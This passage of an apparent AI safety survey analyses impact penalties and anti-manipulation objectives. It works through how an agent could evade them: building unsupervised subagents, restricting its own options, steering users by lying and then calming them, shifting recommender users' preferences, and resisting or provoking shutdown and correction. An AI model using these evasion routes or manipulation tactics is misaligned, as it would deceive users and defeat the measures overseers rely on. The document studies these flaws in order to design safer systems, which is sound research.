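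If the correction has the same probability p on every step, the agent does best to maximize

(1 − p) × average reward of the state + p × average attainable return from the state

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This can be rewritten as a penalty:

average reward − p/(1 − p) × (ability from baseline state − ability from actual state)

The fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correction on each step, serves as the weight λ. It is about 0.01 if the agent expects to wait 100 steps for a correction, and 1 if a correction is as likely as not on each step. The weight therefore depends on how soon the agent expects the designer to correct it. The deterrence condition instead requires the weight to outgrow the profit from harm, and nothing guarantees that p/(1 − p) is that large.

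The baseline in this formula also has no effect on the ranking of policies, because it is the ability that an idle agent would have had, which is the same whatever the real agent does. The agent benefits from every increase in its own abilities, much like the agent that took the sushi. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may try to prevent its own correction in a shared environment. They also say that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and deviation measure "remains more of an art than a science".

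The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world, and that the designer reveals the complete true reward at a time the agent can't influence. These assumptions matter most for manipulation. An assistant that can frighten its user may be able to delay the correction or change its content, and the theorems don't cover that case.

To test whether the game captures side effects, the researchers trained AUP agents and ordinary agents in two grid worlds, replaced the reward after 10 steps and measured the total return. In the world with a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner, the AUP agent did better under 78% of 1,000 random replacement rewards. In the world with a person walking back and forth, it did better under only 49%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When the replacement reward explicitly penalized the side effect, the AUP agent did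 much better in both worlds.

### Lasting gains and repair under each design

In the earlier example, the user never forgets the false story, which earns the assistant an extra reward of 1 every day. A stepwise baseline penalizes the lie only on the day the assistant tells it, and by at most λ, because relative reachability can't exceed 1. However large λ is, an assistant that gives enough weight to future rewards still does best by lying.

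The starting-state and inaction baselines do better here because the comparison is repeated every day. If λ times the daily deviation is above 1, they deter the lie at any discount factor. But honest work also leaves lasting changes. Files the assistant has sorted stay sorted, and the penalty for that difference also recurs daily, so the assistant may gain by undoing its finished work.

AUP can behave differently if the designer leaves out SCALE, as the 2022 paper does. Suppose the one auxiliary goal earns 1 for each day that begins with the user believing the truth, and the assistant can never take the lie back. The lie then incurs a penalty of λγ/(1 − γ), which grows with patience just as the gain does, so a weight λ slightly above 1 deters the lie at any γ close to 1. Dividing by SCALE would cancel this growth.

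This protection depends on the assistant being unable to repair the damage. If it could correct the user's belief in one step by confessing, it would lose only one day of the auxiliary reward by lying, and the penalty would fall to λγ. At γ = 0.995, the weight λ would then have to exceed about 201. The penalty would fall even if the assistant never confessed, because AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent is able to bring about. Harm that the agent could undo but never does may therefore add little to the penalty.

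The same feature weakens both measures against the manipulate-and-recover cycle. Suppose the user can be calm, frightened or half calmed. The lie frightens a calm user, and two repair steps calm them again. Every state is reachable from every other, so undiscounted relative reachability is zero throughout the cycle, and no penalty weight deters it. At γ_r = 0.99 with a stepwise baseline, each of the three steps incurs a penalty of (1 − 0.99²)/3, or about 0.007. The cycle earns 10, while three days of honest work earn 3, so the penalty weight λ must exceed about 350 to deter it. Measured impact falls as the agent gets better at repair. If the assistant learns to calm the user in one step, the half-calmed state disappears and the required weight rises to 800.

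### Protecting people's power instead of the agent's

AUP and the future-task method both measure the agent's own abilities, as Balogh and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) point out. These abilities are at best a stand-in for what people can do. For example, a frightened user may have lost many options even though the assistant has lost none.

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring people's power directly, continuing work from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal that a person might have, the AI system estimates C, the discounted probability that the person would attain it. The person's power, in bits, is

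I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ, a number above 1, favours goals that the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power, and someone left with two has 1. The system then combines these figures across people and over time, giving extra weight to those with the least power, and tends to choose actions that raise the total. It needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal, including their mistakes, but it does not have to know which goals they actually have.

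This is a complete objective, not a penalty added to a task, so there is no separate task reward that could outweigh the harm. So far it is only theory. Heitzig and Potham predict from small worked examples that such a system would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. In one example, where the person errs 10% of the time, it would ask them to confirm their order once. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help.

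A false story that leads people to make worse choices should lower their measured power, so the objective would penalize the assistant's lie even if the assistant could easily retract it. Other lies might raise people's total measured power. Heitzig and Potham expect that the system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, in situations where accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals.

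## How a capable agent can keep its measured impact low

Relative reachability and AUP measure impact by what the agent could do next. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical" because they refer to one particular agent. If an agent can build machines, limit its own options or work through other people, it can keep its measured impact low while changing the world a great deal.

### A second robot outside the formula

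In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to a red button, while a long, winding corridor stays well away from it. The red button stands for a dangerous ability the robot should not gain. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. From n steps away, that goal is worth γ^n.

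Suppose γ is 0.9, the baseline is inaction, and the penalty counts only gains in ability. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, where the auxiliary goal is worth 0.43. On the square next to the button, the goal is worth 0.9, so the robot incurs a penalty of 0.47λ there. If λ is large, its best route is the long corridor.

The robot can do better still by assembling a second robot, or subagent, from three parts lying beside it and sending the subagent through the short corridor. When the subagent is one step from the red button, the first robot is still eight steps away. The penalty is zero because the first robot's own ability to reach the button has not changed, and the formula has no term for what the subagent could do.

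The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could shout "go south" and be obeyed, it could get the red button pressed within about a step, and the penalty would reflect that. The trick also requires that the subagent not press the button itself. If the button lay in the middle of the corridor, the first robot would only have to wait for the subagent to step on it, so the value of the auxiliary goal would rise as the subagent approached. A penalty meant to stop the robot from gaining an ability therefore stops the subagent only from using it. The subagent may become very powerful as long as it does not act on the measured goals.

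The robot can also avoid a penalty for building the subagent. It first programs the subagent to do nothing until the subagent sees that the robot is not heading for the red button, and it attaches the legs last. AUP computes the robot's ability by assuming that the robot does head for the button, in which case the subagent stays still. In reality the robot does something else, so the subagent starts working.

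An obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the formula, but that requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong asks what distinguishes one from a boulder rolling past the button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning south, just as a fixed program can keep a robot from doing so. In his most extreme design, the original agent sits silently in a box inside the subagent, which has promised to obey it only in circumstances that will never arise.

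### Why the stepwise baseline makes this worse

The stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing, so an idle agent is never penalized. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that after an agent has built a subagent, the agent can stay idle forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does. In a world without randomness, this defeats every impact measure that uses the plain stepwise baseline.

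A measure that refers to no particular agent does better with the inaction baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed one, now known as "twenty billion questions". The designer lists a huge number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the agent when these facts differ from what they would have been without the agent. A change counts whether the agent, a subagent or a boulder caused it. The table combines the conclusions of Armstrong's two posts.

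| Measure | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline without rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Subagent mostly neutralizes the limit on power | Penalty disappears |
| Relative reachability | Protection remains | Penalty disappears |
| Twenty billion questions | Subagent makes no difference | Penalty disappears |

Relative reachability holds up because it penalizes only losses of ability. If the robot had to give its own legs to the subagent, it could no longer reach the red button and would incur a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the subagent obedient, so that it could order the subagent to press the button. AUP penalizes losses and gains, so the subagent has to meet both conditions. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card.

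The drawback of twenty billion questions is that someone has to choose a list of facts that a harmful agent would disturb and a harmless one would not. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. The designer therefore has to know which changes people care about, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

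### The defenders' replies on subagents

When Turner first proposed AUP, he expected it to treat creating a high-impact successor as about as impactful as being one. Armstrong's grid is a counterexample, and Krakovna and Turner have responded to it.

A reply under the stepwise post, apparently by Krakovna, argues that the subagent problem is one of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are meant to catch. If the subagent will do something that an auxiliary goal rewards, the rollout predicts it and the agent that built the subagent is penalized. The designer could then choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would achieve, such as one that rewards every state except the one before the subagent existed.

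Armstrong accepts that rollouts restore something like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. But that baseline still allows the subagent to gain power that it doesn't use on the measured goals. He also objects, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that the penalty for building the subagent must be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, and that a subagent can control the measured quantities very finely. The reply concedes that building a subagent may help an agent escape the repeated penalties that rollouts impose when the agent drives on a winding road, where each turn of the wheel prevents a predicted crash.

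Rollouts limit the trick but don't remove it. Almost any useful act changes the starting state, so the suggested goal would penalize sorting files as well as building a subagent. And if building a subagent incurs the penalty only once, a sufficiently patient agent will accept it for a lasting gain.

Turner went further and dropped the separate auxiliary goals, instead penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. A subagent can hold down the agent's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal, such as pressing a red button, while the agent becomes better able to achieve its main goal, but not when the two goals are the same.

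Ofer first pointed out a way around this too, and Turner published Armstrong's account of it alongside the proposal. Suppose the builder programs the subagent to act differently depending on when it is finished. If it is finished on time, it restrains its builder for one turn and then pursues the goal. If it is finished a turn late, it pursues the goal immediately. Working on the subagent and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value, so the work incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the builder does nothing. Turner left this problem open.

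Krakovna had a different objection, that an agent's own reward is a poor guide to what people stand to lose. She imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. Turner's revised measure would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for a pandemic that leaves its ability to design viruses unchanged. Turner accepted that his preliminary equations did not work as well as he wanted, although he remained slightly more hopeful about the approach for superintelligent systems. Neither reply so far solves the subagent problem in general.

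### Paying now for fewer options later

An agent can also keep its measured impact low without building anything. In Armstrong's grid, a robot that could stop itself from turning while it walked could use the short corridor safely, because it couldn't turn toward the red button. This makes the robot time-inconsistent, in the sense that it would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices.

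Another of his grids shows the size of the incentive. A robot starts seven steps from a red button and eight from a blue one, and the direct path to the blue button passes three steps north of the red one. The penalty at each step is the absolute change in γ^n, where n is the distance to the red button. With γ = 0.9, this value rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back to 0.48, so the penalties add up to 0.50. The blue button is worth 0.43 from the start, so with λ = 1 the robot does better by staying where it is.

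The robot could instead bar itself from moving south for 12 turns. Reaching the red button would then take 15 turns, so the robot would incur a one-time penalty of 0.48 − 0.21 = 0.27. Walking to the blue button afterward wouldn't change how soon it could reach the red one, so it would incur no further penalty. The restriction wouldn't hinder the robot, which has no reason to go south. Its total score would be 0.16, higher than for walking unrestricted or staying put. These penalties are undiscounted. With discounting, walking unrestricted would also be worthwhile, but restriction would still score higher.

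Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concludes that the inconsistency arises because the formula measures how well the agent could do if it chose its best policy for each auxiliary goal, not because the stepwise baseline resets every turn. A penalty that depends only on the previous, present and baseline states is an ordinary reward function, and the agent can't lower it merely by having fewer options. But AUP's penalty depends on a maximum over the agent's possible policies, and removing policies can lower that maximum. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem.

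Armstrong qualifies this by noting that a designer could describe the restriction as part of the state, so that "cannot go south" becomes a fact about the world rather than about the list of actions. This new description would make the agent count as time-consistent, but the agent would still move itself into states where it can't go south.

Turner had proved that under his first version of AUP, with the unit of impact held constant, the agent expects to rate any given plan the same way later as it does now. This doesn't rule out the trick, because an agent can consistently prefer the plan "restrict myself, then walk". When Armstrong told him that the underlying problem was the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive.

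A more positive response to Armstrong's example was that such restrictions are sometimes welcome, because an agent might gain power in a narrow way instead of a general one. That seems right if the restriction is permanent and covers the dangerous ability itself. But the penalty gives the agent a reason to choose the least burdensome restriction that lowers its measured impact, and in the example that restriction expires after 12 turns.

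### Freezing people or working through them

One reader of Armstrong's subagent post traced the loophole to AUP not distinguishing subagents from people. The reader considered deleting the baseline term so that the formula would penalize the agent for high ability, however it arose. But that would give the agent a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal.

Turner had worked on this dilemma before he proposed AUP. Suppose an agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it. If the agent's penalty includes the breakage, the agent has a reason to keep people from acting, which Turner called "clinginess". If the penalty excludes what people do, the agent can get people to do damage on its behalf, which he called "scapegoating".

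Turner first tried to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. At each step, his formula compares what would happen with and without the agent's latest action, and it penalizes only the differences that actually occur, so a person's choice to break the vase doesn't count against the agent. But he recognized that this makes the penalty useless to the extent that the agent can manipulate people. He doubted that any formula free of value judgments could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it.

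The alternative is to use the inaction baseline and count people's reactions too. This brings back offsetting, because if the agent deflects an asteroid, everything people do afterwards counts as a departure from the baseline. The baseline is also strange, because people who saw an expensive AI do nothing would probably conclude that the design had failed and build another one. The comparison would then include whatever that one did.

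A commenter replied that the danger of freezing people may be overstated, since putting them in stasis is a very large effect, and that a penalty on people's reactions might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. This is a reasonable defence of the inaction baseline, because people in the imagined world go on with their lives, but not of the starting-state baseline. Even with the inaction baseline, the agent gains by steering people back toward what they would have done without it.

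Turner later argued that the mistake was to think about "effects on the world" at all. AUP measures changes in the agent's own abilities against a baseline that is updated as events unfold, so a person who breaks a vase doesn't normally add to the penalty. He concluded that AUP gives the agent no incentive for scapegoating and little for clinginess. He also expected the agent to avoid anything that would change its chance of being shut down, which would make it careful about acts that people might disapprove of. But he noted that it might still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out.

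The stepwise baseline deals with clinginess better than with manipulation. Like a subagent that takes no orders, a user who believes the assistant's false story acts without further instructions, and much of what follows may leave the assistant's measured abilities unchanged. By the next day, the belief is part of the baseline. Rollouts would catch the user's later actions only if they affected what the assistant could achieve on its auxiliary goals.

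Turner also listed ways to game his penalty, including concealing a plan so that people react to it less. His proposed remedy, "intent verification", adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This rules the action out, because no plan can earn more than 1. Intent verification might eliminate many schemes whose only purpose is to lower the original penalty. But the assistant's false story would pass the test, because it brings in the tasks the assistant is rewarded for.

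### Quantilal control

These tricks exploit a particular formula for harm. Quantilal control, proposed by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, uses a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a careful human assistant, and a limit on how much harm that policy does on average, so it doesn't need such a formula. It extends quantilization, which Taylor introduced in 2015. A basic quantilizer takes the actions a trusted source might choose, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from some top fraction. Kosoy applies the idea to whole policies in a finite MDP.

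The designer knows the reward but not the penalty. The penalty can be any non-negative function of the state, as long as its discounted average under the reference policy is at most 1. The quantilal policy is the one with the best guaranteed score when an adversary chooses the penalty. That guaranteed score is

average reward − η × largest value of Z(s) / Z_ref(s)

Here Z(s) is the share of discounted time that the agent's policy spends in state s, Z_ref(s) is the same share for the reference policy, and η sets how much a unit of unknown penalty counts. The ratio appears because the adversary's best strategy is to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most relative to the reference policy. If the agent visits a state that the reference policy never visits, the penalty there can be arbitrarily large, so no score is guaranteed.

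If η equals the average amount by which the stated reward exceeds the true reward under the reference policy, then the guaranteed score is a lower bound on the true reward the agent will earn.

This approach handles the manipulate-and-recover cycle well. In the three-step version, the user spends a third of the time calm, a third frightened and a third half calmed, and the assistant earns 3.33 per step instead of 1. Suppose a careful human assistant leaves the user in each of the two disturbed states only 0.1% of the time. The cycle's largest ratio is then about 333, and any η above about 0.007 deters it. Calming the user quickly doesn't hide the time they spent frightened. However, the best policy then frightens the user as often as the human does, because matching the human's rate doesn't increase the largest ratio.

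Building a subagent doesn't help the agent here if the reference policy never builds one, because the subagent is part of the state of the world. The score doesn't include an estimate of the agent's own abilities, so removing options can't lower the penalty the way it does under AUP. The penalty may fall on any state, including one in which a person has been manipulated, so the designer doesn't have to decide which human actions to attribute to the agent.

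Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy always exists, and that with ordinary discounting one exists that depends only on the present state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find both the policy and its guaranteed score in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Quantilal control is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in a known MDP.

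She also studied what happens as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the reference policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the guaranteed score converges to a finite limit no lower than the smallest reward minus η. But the quantilal policy may keep changing slightly as γ approaches 1, unlike a Blackwell-optimal policy.

A finite limit doesn't guarantee restraint. Suppose the user never forgets a false story, and the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of telling one each day. At γ = 0.995, the reference policy spends about 0.02% of its discounted time with a deceived user, while an assistant that lies on the first day spends 99.5%. The ratio is about 5,000, so even a small η deters the lie. But the reference policy will eventually lie too, so at γ = 0.9999999 it spends about 91% of its discounted time with a deceived user. The ratio then falls to 1.1, and the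 protection almost disappears. If the reference policy never lies, the ratio is infinite at every discount factor.

The main drawback of quantilal control, which MONA shares, is that the agent can't depart far from its reference. It can't use a brilliant new strategy that no human assistant would ever use and that leads to states the human never reaches. Kosoy's results also assume a finite, fully observed world with known dynamics, and she left learning in an unknown world to later work.

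*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a related method for learning systems, which penalizes a policy for visiting states and taking actions in different proportions from a base policy. For each state and action, the method divides the new policy's frequency by the base policy's. Its measure, the χ² divergence, is the average of these ratios over the new policy's steps, minus 1, whereas quantilal control uses the largest ratio. The learning algorithm can't compute the divergence or the ratios directly, so it estimates them during training. An average is easier to work with, but it gives less protection against rare disasters. If the new policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps and the base policy visits it once in 100 million, the ratio is 10,000, but that state adds only 1 to the average.

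## Penalties on changing what people want or decide

Manipulation is harder to penalize than a physical side effect such as a broken vase, which a camera could record. Manipulation changes what a person believes or wants, but so do teaching, honest advice and accurate warnings. A penalty for manipulation has to separate the harmful changes from the rest, and the person best placed to judge may be the one whose beliefs or wants the agent has changed.

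Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She would then approve of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

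### What would count as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues define influence, which is easier to define than manipulation. A policy influences a person if, compared with an AI system that does nothing, it changes the probabilities of the different ways their cognitive state could develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition covers what happened to Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist. It also covers tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change, so a penalty on influence would penalize good teaching.

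Another approach, from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), counts an influence as intentional if the agent affects some part of the world and has an incentive to control it. Roughly, the agent has this incentive if its action can change that part of the world and that change can affect its reward. Applying the definition doesn't require inspecting the agent's inner workings. It distinguishes the assistant that frightens its user to get more tasks from one that alarms the user by accident. But a tutor whose reward depends on exam results also has an incentive to change what its students believe, so intention doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching either.

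The definition used so far, influence that the person would not endorse, does separate them, but somebody must decide which version of the person's endorsement counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics may not settle this, since the same numbers describe both Bob and a woman who grows to welcome her personal trainer.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

A recommender system chooses which items to show its users, usually to get as much engagement as possible. A recommender that plans ahead can gain by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to penalize this without defining which changes are bad. They listed a few ways preferences could change that they trusted not to be very harmful, called these "safe shifts", and penalized the recommender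 for departing from them.

They used two comparisons. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, the preferences develop as they would if the user received random recommendations, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender. These comparisons correspond to the starting-state and inaction baselines for side effects. The distance from a safe shift is

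distance = appeal to present preferences − appeal to safe preferences

where both terms concern the items that the user actually chooses. The distance is large if the user has come to love things that they would otherwise have disliked. The training objective adds up engagement, appeal to the initial preferences and appeal to the "natural" ones, with equal weights. Dividing that sum by three gives engagement minus one third of each distance, so this is an ordinary penalty with λ = 1/3.

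The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They designed the users to choose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. They trained recommenders that looked one step ahead and others that planned further, with and without the penalty. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

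| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to initial preferences | Appeal to natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into a narrow region far from where they had started. The penalty largely prevented this. It also lowered engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. Planning ahead made the unpenalized recommender worse on the combined measure and the penalized one better, probably because only a recommender that looks ahead can avoid a preference shift that takes several steps.

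In the last row, the users' choices matched their initial preferences better than their present ones, so the distance from the initial preferences was negative, which raised the recommender's score. Because the formula allows negative distances, a recommender can raise its score by serving people what they used to like.

A company could not train on its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network on records of past choices and used it in place of the users. A penalized recommender trained on this model scored 15.52 with the actual simulated users, nearly as much as one trained directly on them. The model was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated the unpenalized long-term recommender's appeal to natural preferences at 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked both penalized long-term recommenders above both unpenalized ones.

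Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. They also expect the penalty to be too cautious, because no list of safe preference shifts is complete. If a recommender introduced someone to a kind of music they came to love, the formula would probably penalize the change.

### When a harm penalty changes nothing

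A penalty in the objective can also have no effect at any weight. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) study a recommender that never shows harmful items. The user either clicks on a recommended item or looks elsewhere, where harmful items are available.

Let p be the probability of a click, and let h be the probability that the user picks something harmful when they look elsewhere. The probability of harm is then (1 − p)h, and the recommender's score is

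p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If the user's preferences are fixed, h is a constant. A higher p then gives a higher score whatever λ is, so the best policy is to show the items the user likes most (Theorem 1 in the paper). If the recommender may show at most a fixed number of items, the proof assumes only that more appealing items never make a click less likely. If the limit applies to the average number of items instead, the proof also assumes that the click probability rises more and more slowly as the items' total appeal grows.

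The penalty isn't failing in this model, because every click keeps the user away from harmful items, so the policy that gets the most clicks also does the least harm. The danger is that a designer may use this formula for people whose preferences do change. The objective would then appear to account for harm, but the recommender would only maximize clicks.

Chee and colleagues then assume that each choice moves the user's tastes toward the chosen item, while the user's inherent tastes pull them back, so h now depends on what the recommender shows. Suppose users click on a violent film 80% of the time, but a steady supply of violent films raises h to 0.3. They click on a comedy 75% of the time, and comedies leave h at 0.1. The scores are 0.8 − 0.06λ for the violent film and 0.75 − 0.025λ for the comedy, so the comedy is better once λ exceeds about 1.4. A designer who treats h as fixed would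 choose the violent film at every weight λ.

Theorem 3 shows that one natural remedy can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. The remedy is to find the best policy for the user's present tastes, work out where those tastes will settle under that policy, and then optimize again for the new tastes. λ drops out because each round treats tastes as fixed. A company that periodically retrains its recommender on its users' latest tastes would be doing something similar.

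The researchers' own method calculates how the settled tastes respond to a change in policy. They tested it by simulating the reactions of 100 users per test, with taste profiles learned from real film ratings. A film counted as harmful if its parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. For science-fiction films, the method with λ = 100 had a 3.7% probability of a harmful choice and an 81% click rate, compared with 5.4% and 75% for the policy that assumes fixed tastes. The advantage was smaller for other genres. For fantasy films, the alternating procedure did equally little harm and got slightly more clicks.

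Chee and colleagues' better policy prevents harm by changing users' preferences. It recommends films that are unlike the harmful ones and that users will come to click on more often. The penalty on preference shifts would count this change as harm.

### Eight ways to choose a judge

Every formula of this kind depends on whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for an AI system that serves a person whose preferences change.

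| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Can make it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Can lock in their starting views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that path, and can still cause bad influence |
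| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Requires a contested moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

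Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. Under this objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is optimal even if the system acts only once, because Bob judges the action after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models using people's ratings of finished answers. A model trained this way could get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

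Initial reward can still lead an assistant to change people, even though later changes in what they want can't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet, he comes to dislike the life and rates every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his first opinion counts. Natural shifts reward fails in the same example, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

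The 2022 penalty on preference shifts combines three rewards (real-time, initial and natural-shifts) to hedge against choosing the wrong one. That seems sensible when nobody knows which is right, but each can reward bad influence in some situations, and their errors won't necessarily cancel.

Under ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, a policy is acceptable only if each version the person could become rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing, so every version has a veto. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This rule protects Bob, because his original self would veto the conspiracy theories. But the tired woman would also veto her trainer's first nudge, so the rule prevents welcome influence too.

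Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious, and that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. A designer therefore can't choose a λ that corrects a harm term based on the wrong self's judgment.

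### Removing the incentive instead of pricing the influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to avoid choosing a judge. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to rank them. Instead of charging the agent for changing the delicate part, they stop it from earning anything through such a change:

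score of an action = expected return if the delicate part develops as it would after a default action

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" proposes a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward by permitted paths. The paper proves that this objective removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate part of the state.

In the paper's main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores the agent as if the person were still blocking the short path. Pushing them therefore gains the agent nothing,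 and it takes the long path.

The agent still responds to what has really happened. If one of its occasional random actions pushes the person into the water, it takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often desirable. However, the objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

When applied to the assistant, this method handles both main counterexamples. The extra tasks reach the assistant through the user's false belief, so the score is calculated as though the user still believed what they would have believed after honest work. In that calculation, the false story brings in no extra tasks, however long the user would have believed it and however quickly the assistant could calm them. If telling the story lowers the score even slightly, honest work scores higher, and nobody has to set a penalty weight.

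But the method also removes credit for good influence, so a tutor with this objective would have no reason to teach. If the assistant truthfully warns the user that a file is damaged and the user restores it, the assistant gets no credit, because that benefit also reaches the reward through the user's beliefs.

The method also doesn't prevent influence that the agent has no incentive to cause. It is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", so that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. But they also warn that the content that most interests a user, given their present worldview, might be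 the content that radicalizes them. A recommender that chose content only to interest the user would then radicalize them without any incentive to do so.

Their second experiment shows a milder version of this. Simulated users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build users' loyalty. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but considerable drift remained. A recommender that predicts well keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in them. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

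A penalty on preference shifts would apply to this drift whatever its cause, which is one advantage of penalizing influence. Both methods require knowing how the person would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone can't provide the quantity their method needs, so the designer has to simulate it or make further assumptions. The designer must also decide where the delicate part begins and ends, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

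### Accepting correction without provoking it

People may also decide to correct an agent or shut it down, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to influence that decision. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it. Turner, who developed AUP, added that a corrigible agent should have no incentive to manipulate people, and asked whether any reward could produce such an agent.

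In his example, the agent acts for 10 steps and receives a reward only for its final state. It can end up in one of three places, A, B or C. At the start it can disable the correction mechanism and then go to any of them. If it doesn't, people give it a new policy that takes it to the place they choose.

Suppose the reward depends only on which place the agent reaches. If people would send it to A, it could prefer being corrected only if it valued reaching A after a correction more than reaching A without one. The two rewards are equal, so it can at best be indifferent, and only if A is already its favourite place. To be indifferent to corrections toward all three places, it must value the places equally, and then it has no reason to do anything in particular.

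Suppose instead that the reward also depends on whether people have corrected the agent. For the agent to strictly prefer every correction, the worst corrected ending must earn more reward than the best uncorrected one. A reward of 2 for every corrected ending and 1 for every other would do this. But if people were happy with the agent and didn't plan to correct it, it could gain 1 by manipulating them into correcting it. A reward on final states therefore can't make the agent strictly prefer every correction without also rewarding it for provoking correction.

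Turner noted a related problem that arises when the correction depends on what the agent does. The more kinds of correction people might make, the more likely one of them suits the agent's original goal. The agent then has less reason to avoid correction and more reason to steer people toward the correction it prefers.

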